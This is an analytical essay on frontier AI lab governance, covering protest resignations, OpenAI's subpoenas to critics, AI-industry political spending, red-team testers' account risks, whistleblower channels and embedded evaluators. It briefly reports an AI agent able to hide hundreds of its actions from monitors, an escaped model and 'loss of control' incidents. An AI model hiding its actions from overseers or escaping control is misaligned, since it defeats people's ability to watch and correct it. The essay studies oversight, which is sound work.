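The evidence best supports the view that incidents and regulation changed the companies' positions, and that staff made it easier for the companies to say so. The endorsements only expressed agreement, while the pauses changed what the companies did, but the incidents would probably have caused most of the pauses without the staff's influence. Staff may have had a larger effect earlier and more gradually, since executives who had listened to safety researchers for years were better prepared to see an escaped model as a warning and not just as an embarrassing bug. Such gradual influence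 has no specific date to compare with the dates of the companies' decisions.

### How much weight a resignation deserves

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of their colleagues. Contented employees tend to stay, people who leave for better pay seldom write essays about it, and anyone explaining a departure is tempted to blame the employer. People who have already earned a fortune can also afford to leave. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* asked in its headline whether Robinson was a reliable narrator, a reasonable question given that Robinson has a public relations firm.

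Selection matters a great deal when a critic describes the mood of a workplace, so we can't infer from Robinson's essay that most of OpenAI's staff think its culture is broken. It matters much less for a claim that someone can check, such as the two and a half hours between the alarm and the end of the training run. Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe is also checkable, and it has support from people who did not resign, including Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cited, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. That is consistent with the claim that AI "could" kill everyone, though many readers of Coxon's posts probably imagined a higher number.

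Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check. Say that we think it equally likely that Hubinger's figure of 10% is right and that the true risk over the decade is only 1%. If the decade then passes safely, the probability that he was right falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

Ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence against his forecast, because he expected to survive them too. If the disaster happened, nobody would be left to confirm that he was right. The forecast is still meaningful, but outsiders have to judge it by its reasoning because they can't wait for the result.

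Smaller predictions are more useful. Robinson's claim that failures will recur and grow should become testable within a year or two, if labs report incidents consistently. They would have to include minor incidents, because a company that became more open could otherwise appear more dangerous. Coxon's warning about the end of 2027 is harder to test, because he said only that things could be out of control by then.

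The most practical objection to resigning is that it removes a dissenting voice. Robinson oversaw OpenAI's public reports on the risks of its models, and his successor may be less willing to insist on an awkward paragraph. Robinson himself wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for deeper changes. But he wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy sprinting to consider large changes, let alone make them, and that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside. If that is accurate, he gave up less influence than his job title suggests.

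Coxon had less to lose in this respect because he had been at Anthropic for four months and did not work on its safeguards. He had already tried switching to a company he thought was better, as Hirschman's dissatisfied customer would, and had decided that the danger came from the race between the two companies.

Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed at Anthropic, where he can still argue with its leaders and threaten to leave. But staying is only useful if the company listens, and an employee who has said publicly that there is no plan will find it harder to justify staying each year that passes without one.

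## Subpoenas, political spending and access: pressure on outside critics

A frontier lab can put pressure on outside critics even though they have no job at the company to lose and no shares in it. It can subpoena their documents in a lawsuit, its executives can fund campaigns against those who run for office, and it can close the accounts of those who test its models. None of this is improper in itself, since companies have to defend themselves in court, may take part in politics and must keep criminals off their products.

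### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

In an American civil case, each side can use a subpoena to demand relevant documents from people outside the dispute. In federal court, a lawyer can issue one without asking a judge. A recipient who objects in writing can withhold the disputed documents unless a judge orders her to produce them, but she will probably still have to pay a lawyer for advice.

OpenAI could send such subpoenas because of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against it. Fortune (2025) reported that a federal judge refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company but offered an early trial. In counterclaims filed the next month, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a relentless campaign to take the company down. OpenAI had a legal reason to ask whether Musk had secretly paid a charity to attack it, because such a payment would have been evidence of that campaign.

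Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, was an obvious group for OpenAI to question because it had filed an amicus brief (arguments offered to a court by an outsider) supporting some of Musk's arguments. It was also working on SB 53, a California bill that would make frontier developers publish safety information and would protect whistleblowers. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

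### What OpenAI asked for

Calvin waited until 10 October, after the governor had signed SB 53, to tell the story publicly because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the nine document requests, which thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces in full.

Five of the requests were about dealings with Musk, and two of those also covered dealings with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. One request was about bids to buy OpenAI, for which Musk had offered $97.4 billion that February. But OpenAI also asked for the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

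Calvin says that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, so the group could answer the questions about Musk in a sentence. The request about SB 53 was far more intrusive because it covered Calvin's private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. People who have left a lab often take their concerns to groups like Encode, and OpenAI could have learned from these messages who had done so and what they had said. An insider who hears about such a request has a new reason to keep quiet, even if the group refuses to comply.

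Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring but had taken no part in Musk's case. He too received a subpoena at home, in Oklahoma, in which OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources and all documents about the company's governance and potential investors. He wrote that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom the group had discussed the restructuring. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to an NBC News count cited by Futurism.

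The recipients described the burden mainly as stress, legal work and lost time. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Johnston suspected that OpenAI might have wanted to bury his group in paperwork while California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that he later tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer refused him, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

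Sending a subpoena is much cheaper than answering one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI pays its lawyers $5,000 to draft the first subpoena and $1,000 to adapt it for each of six more groups, for a total of $11,000. If each of the seven groups pays a lawyer $20,000 to study the demand and object, together they spend $140,000. OpenAI's $11,000 would be negligible to the company, but $20,000 could be several months' pay for a junior employee at a small nonprofit.

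### OpenAI's explanation and the court's ruling

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with its critics. He found it odd that a safety group had sided with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, likewise described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon called subpoenas routine and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the deputy in this case had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

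Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed most of this. He wrote that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode's brief had included information about its funding. He also named three groups, The Midas Project, Eko and LASST, that had received subpoenas without filing one. Like Encode, all three had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Page had worked with several of these groups, so he was not neutral, but the documents support his point about how much OpenAI asked for.

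The choice of groups is weaker evidence against OpenAI than Page suggests. A company that believes a rival is secretly paying for a campaign against its restructuring will naturally question the campaigners. But that suspicion cannot explain why OpenAI demanded every document about a state transparency bill, whether or not the document mentioned Musk. Kwon's remark about negotiation may explain the wording, since lawyers often ask at first for more than they expect to get. But Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objection. Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers, in which Calvin's side denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others.

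No court is publicly known to have ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Calvin and thezvi both noted that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's demands for documents in the Musk case, but that decision didn't concern the nonprofits' subpoenas. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in August the judge blocked, for the time being, further demands about Musk's bid and any role Meta played in it. He had allowed some of them earlier, but reconsidered after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. The ruling makes it more plausible that OpenAI's lawyers were overreaching generally, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to frighten its critics.

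Timothy Lee, a journalist, said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" was extremely hyperbolic. Lee thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Poor supervision could plausibly explain why the requests were so broad, but it is a weaker excuse because Kwon defended the broadest ones when he learned of the reaction, rather than withdrawing them.

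He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other rules. OpenAI's letter to the governor proposed treating a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's AI code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the main requirements. Asking for a generous exemption is ordinary lobbying, and Encode was free to argue against it. Demanding Encode's private messages is different, because they could have shown OpenAI how its opponents planned to argue their case.

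### Joshua Achiam's objection

On the day Calvin published his account, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to his employer's conduct under his own name. He said first that he might be risking his whole career, then wrote that "this doesn't seem great", as Goldman reported. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought people come to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody objects to, and he called his post his pushback.

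Achiam compared the subpoenas with OpenAI's old exit agreements, and called Daniel Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" for resisting those agreements. In 2024, Achiam was reassured by how fast the company corrected that mistake. But OpenAI is not known to have apologised for the subpoenas, and Kwon said only that the period for demanding documents had closed.

Achiam kept his job. About four months later, OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a routine reorganisation, Data Phoenix reported. In July 2026 he announced that he was leaving after almost nine years. He told staff that no single incident had caused his decision, according to AInauten's summary of a Wired article, *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

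These events are not good evidence that OpenAI punished Achiam. OpenAI had already broken up the teams of Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, so the closure of another is little guide to its motive. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted that several other people in safety or ethics roles left at around the same time as Achiam, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Still, part of the mission alignment team's job had been to check that OpenAI's own conduct fitted its mission, so closing it removed a natural place for objections like Achiam's, whatever the company's reason.

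### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the state's law on frontier AI and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC, spent about $8 million to stop him. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Newsday (2026) described Leading the Future as angered by his legislation.

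Its best-known donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, according to a count by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The money was their own, whereas Anthropic gave to the opposing side as a company. In February 2026 it pledged $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By the time Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* appeared, Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. The spending totals and results below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million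 Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light set of national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

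Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). It is unclear whether Leading the Future caused the defeat. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and Public First spent nearly twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent to beat him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a simple victory for AI money.

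The November results were mixed. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting general-election candidates by November. Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

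### Political competition or punishment?

After his defeat, Bores told supporters that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to "make me an example" (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Some evidence supports this. Leading the Future borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Intercept described that PAC as punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules while giving money to allies in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Leading the Future says it supports politicians who want a smart national framework.

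But Bores was not only a critic. He had written a law that binds AI companies and was running for a seat where he could write more. People who think his law is harmful are entitled to campaign against him, just as Anthropic is entitled to fund people who support it. Nobody demanded his private messages, and voters decided the outcome.

It would be a clearer case of punishment if a company's executives spent $8 million to defeat a candidate who agreed with the company about every bill but had once accused it of lying. They would have no policy to gain, so the spending would serve only to deter criticism. Encode and The Midas Project were closer to this hypothetical case than Bores was, since neither was seeking public office.

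Legitimate spending can still frighten other legislators. A state representative considering an AI bill may notice the $8 million and not expect anyone to spend $15 million on her behalf. The advertisements may not tell voters that AI is the issue, because Leading the Future planned to run them on subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI. Supporters of stricter rules use the same kind of pressure, so a legislator may fear Anthropic's money as well as Brockman's. The Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against a sitting California congressman, who lost, and said it would oppose candidates backed by the industry, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

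### Testers who can lose their accounts

Independent researchers who test AI models usually need an account with the company they are investigating. The company's terms of service generally forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, so researchers may have to break the terms to do their work.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone plan a poisoning. She has to ask it in all the ways a determined poisoner might try, and the company's automatic filters may not be able to distinguish her from a real poisoner. If the company closes her account, she can't finish the study or check whether a later version is safer. The company could also threaten to sue her for breach of contract, or claim that she broke laws against unauthorised computer access.

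Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the risk of losing an account may deter many researchers from testing AI models. They found that companies often claim in their documentation to support independent research but don't state when testing would break their rules. Many researchers were hesitant to test OpenAI's models, even though the company often enforced its policy laxly. Meta's Llama models were popular with testers because anyone could download and test them without an account. Researchers may therefore favour models that are easy to study, even if other models need testing more.

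Some companies have carried out the threat to cut off access. The artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of film stills. He says Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results and again when he opened a new account.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and reported dangerous flaws responsibly. The company would also protect these researchers' accounts, for example by letting a university or another independent body vouch for them, or by offering an independent appeal to anyone it suspended. The student could then register her study in advance. If a filter still closed her account, someone other than the company she was criticising would decide whether to restore it.

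Companies can object that a criminal could pose as a researcher, and that this matters more as models become more capable. That risk is a good reason to check researchers' identities and limit the most dangerous experiments. It is a much weaker reason to let the company alone judge its critics' good faith, because a tester who finds an embarrassing flaw will seem less sincere to the company.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to sue good-faith researchers who report ordinary security flaws, such as a hole in a website, under their disclosure rules. Both have also paid selected outsiders to try to break their models' safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs such reward programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. But in a reward programme, the company chooses the testers and what they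 test. When OpenAI invited people in 2025 to look for ways around its biological safeguards, it made them sign a confidentiality agreement covering what they found. Testers who accept such terms may lose the right to tell the public that they got past the safeguards.

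## Internal reporting channels and outside evaluators

Outside testers often need insiders to tell them where to look. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, proposed rules for how insiders could pass on what they know. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known computer scientists, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

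### What the signatories asked for

The letter asked each company to make four commitments:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let them raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets;
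4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. No lab appears to have accepted all four commitments.

The labs have made the most progress on contracts. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, to promise that any non-disparagement clause it still used would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

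A company will find the promise about confidential information the hardest to accept, because someone has to decide when the other processes have failed. If an employee reports a danger on Monday and has heard nothing by Friday, she may think the process has failed while her managers think she has not waited long enough. A company that made the promise could end up having this argument with every leaker. Fixed deadlines would prevent most of these arguments, so the company has its own reasons to want a well-designed channel.

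### How a good channel would handle a concern

In a well-designed system, the engineer who learns that her lab released a model before a biosecurity test had finished reports it through a website that an outside firm runs for the lab. Contractors and former employees can use the site too, because contractors do some of the testing and people may understand a problem only after they have left. The site accepts concerns about any serious danger from the company's models and any breach of its published safety policy. The engineer therefore doesn't have to work out whether the early release was illegal, which it may well not have been.

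The person reporting stays anonymous, but the reporting site gives her a case number and a password so that investigators can send her questions. If they couldn't, a single missing date could end the inquiry. No software can make her completely safe, however, because if she quotes from a test log that only eight people saw, anyone trying to identify her has only those eight to consider.

Companies also have good tools for such searches. AIWI's list of anonymous cases includes a February 2026 account of OpenAI's security team using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories with internal messages and documents, to identify who had access to leaked information. The same method would work on a complaint. The lab's rules should therefore forbid anyone to try to identify the person who reported, and the outside firm should let that person check its summary before the company sees it.

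Normally a compliance officer from outside the engineer's department investigates her report. If she accuses the head of safety, the site sends the report straight to directors who are not executives. If she accuses the chief executive, those directors hire an outside investigator and promise beforehand to publish the main findings. The site should choose the route automatically, because an official who reads every report before forwarding it could warn the person accused. That person needs a chance to respond before the investigation ends, since the engineer may be mistaken.

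European Union law gives employers seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to respond to it. Three months is a long time if millions of people are already using the model, so somebody should decide within days whether to restrict it during the inquiry. When the inquiry ends, the investigators tell the engineer what they found and what the company will do, even if they think she was wrong. Employees who hear nothing tend to assume nothing happened, which encourages the sense of futility that Milliken and her colleagues found in their interviews. If the deadline passes without an answer, the engineer may take her concern to an outside body named in the policy.

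A promise not to retaliate is worth little unless someone checks that the company keeps it. If an engineer complains, the company could have someone outside her department review any dismissal, transfer or poor appraisal she receives in the next two years. But HR can't protect an employee whose name it doesn't know. An engineer who wants to stay anonymous could give her name only to an outside firm. The firm could then request her records together with those of fifty colleagues who never complained, so the company couldn't tell which of them had.

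### What the companies have published

Outsiders can't compare the labs' channels properly because few of the rules are public. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. At the time, AIWI was campaigning for the others to publish theirs.

The table uses public documents from 2024 and 2025. Later versions may contain more, and a company may have internal rules on points marked "not public".

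| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main public text | Raising Concerns Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 | Google's code of conduct | Meta's code of conduct | A short passage in its risk framework |
| Who may report | Employees; the hotline also takes contractors | Staff | Google's workforce | Meta's workforce | Employees |
| Subjects | Suspected breaches of law or company policy | Breaches of the safety policy | Breaches of the code, other policies or the law | Breaches of the code, other policies or the law | Imminent threats to public safety |
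| To whom | Managers, company officials or the hotline | The official responsible for the safety policy | Managers, HR or a helpline | Managers, HR or a helpline | Government agencies; internal route not public |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the hotline | Yes | Guaranteed by law for accounting complaints | Guaranteed by law for accounting complaints | Not public |
| If a senior figure is accused | Not public | Board members hear reports about the responsible official; others not public | The board's audit committee hears accounting complaints; others not public | The board's audit committee hears accounting complaints; others not public | Not public |
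| Deadline for an answer | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Retaliation | Forbidden; later checks not public | Promises protection; later checks not public | Forbidden; later checks not public | Forbidden; later checks not public | Says protections exist, without details |

Anthropic's text is the most specific about breaches of the company's own safety policy, but it is narrow, because a researcher who thinks the policy itself is reckless isn't reporting a breach of it. Google's and Meta's codes cover the whole company but contain little about dangerous models. An accountant at Google who suspects false accounts has a clearer published route to the directors than a researcher who suspects an unsafe model. The missing deadlines have mattered less since January 2026, when California began requiring large labs to give certain safety staff monthly updates on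 their reports.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are less informative about reporting channels than they look. Its December 2025 index covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas. Outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged these grades into an overall one. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute assesses whistleblowing as part of governance, along with matters such as company structure, so a company could raise its overall grade without improving its hotline. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, although the experts who set the grades don't work for it.

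A published policy doesn't show whether employees believe it. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, has surveyed insiders about this, but it is likely to have reached people who were already worried. Nobody has published a survey of a representative sample of frontier lab staff.

### Do internal channels work?

All six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI studied tried internal channels before going outside. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. This is good evidence that whistleblowers don't rush to the press, but weak evidence that internal channels fail, because when a channel works there is usually no public case for AIWI to find.

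Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, examined medication errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but found that they recorded more. She argued that this was because nurses in these units were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes, whereas nurses elsewhere hid them.

Edmondson went on to study psychological safety, her term for a shared belief that team members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting an error or disagreeing with the boss. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes, and teams that did so performed better. The study covered only one company and didn't randomly assign teams to managers, so it can't rule out that success made people feel safe.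 It also suggests that a hotline is second best to a team where people discuss problems freely, because in such a team the engineer would have mentioned the unfinished test at a meeting.

The best evidence on formal channels comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which uses more than a million internal reports from over 900 American listed companies, supplied by the hotline operator NAVEX. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, after adjusting for differences such as size. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the difference between an average company and one with clearly more reports than most, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

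This doesn't prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, because a company with good managers may both encourage reports and stay out of court. Many reports also concerned ordinary matters such as harassment or expenses, and no lawsuit follows when a lab takes a reckless but legal risk and no harm results. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

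A low number of reports is even harder to interpret. Suppose one lab has 100 serious problems a year and its employees report 5% of them, while another has 10 and its employees report half. Both boards see five reports. If the first lab's directors treat the low figure as a success, managers learn to keep it low, and the easiest way to do that is to discourage people from reporting.

A board could estimate the missing reports by comparing them with problems that somebody else found. Imagine that outside evaluators discover 20 serious problems that employees already knew about, and that employees had reported only 4 of them. This suggests that the channel hears about a fifth of what employees know. If it received 30 well-founded reports that year, the total number of problems known to staff is about

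30 ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 150

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if the evaluators search independently. If they read the employees' reports first, they will find the same problems again, and the estimate will be too low.

OpenAI may soon have an outside list of this kind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 and said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has accepted his count. If the incidents are genuine, it would be useful to know how many of them employees had warned about beforehand.

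### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a lab with access to its staff and systems. An employee who doesn't trust her managers can take a concern to the evaluator instead.

Until recently, most evaluators worked outside the companies, using whatever the companies chose to send them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that evaluators often had limited access, information and time. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has had better access than most. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR received the unredacted text and a draft of the company's internal review, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed part of a later Anthropic report, it could read five passages withheld from the public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"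 section* (2026).

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR was right to tell readers this, but they couldn't know what the post would have contained without this requirement.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more independence. In September, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival, and one idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch them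 work. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

Three days later, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic likened the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates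 METR's independence, since a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom at Anthropic. Organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks on those terms.

OpenAI had already tried a more restricted arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI escorted them on site, and their company devices never left the building. One weakness they found let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to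 The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. A company has good reason to withhold instructions for evading a monitor, at least until it has fixed the monitor. It is harder to justify stopping evaluators from saying what kind of information was redacted.

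### Who may talk to an evaluator

On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR would study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error. Transluce would check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would examine models' inner workings. The table compares Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed, with the two earlier arrangements.

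| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Accompanied visits; some technical staff | An agreed list of topics; no internal Slack |
| Staff who may talk freely | All, outside the excluded subjects | Some technical staff had contact; wider rules not public | Those OpenAI has approved in advance |
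| Publication | No company veto | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | The evaluators could not disclose them independently | Confidential material only; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Outside the excluded subjects, Anthropic employees can talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, without asking their manager first. But Anthropic could still learn what they said. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect them better.

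Apollo's terms give an OpenAI employee much less protection. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unlisted employee who wanted to report her own manager would reveal herself to the company by asking to talk, so she would be safer using the anonymous hotline. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but they would have to guess which employees have something to say.

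Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an employee can misremember a test or repeat gossip, and a careful assessor would want to check. But an independent assessor would normally decide for itself when it had checked enough.

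Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, Boise State Public Radio reported. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after investigating his contact with an outside researcher, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

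The programme is an improvement on testing a finished model from outside. But thezvi noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, where an insider would be most useful. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has only six weeks at first and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

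All these evaluators depend on the labs for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" in which they also face possible conflicts of interest. Money is only part of the problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its own list of updates, so it can risk displeasing a company, but it still can't examine an internal model if the company refuses access.

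Google and Meta have done less than Anthropic and OpenAI. All four took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Google, Meta and xAI's parent company also signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. None of the three has announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic. The accord has no legal force, and a company might satisfy it by having an auditor spend a week reading documents.

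### Lawyers and peers

An insider who doubts both the hotline and the evaluators can get advice before choosing either. AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer even before raising a concern internally, because what she has signed and whom she tells first can affect her protection. It keeps a directory of lawyers who work for free. Three of the six named whistleblowers it studied are known to have had legal support, and it thinks the true number may be higher. The Signals Network, another nonprofit in its directory, also urges people who plan to stay anonymous to find a lawyer early.

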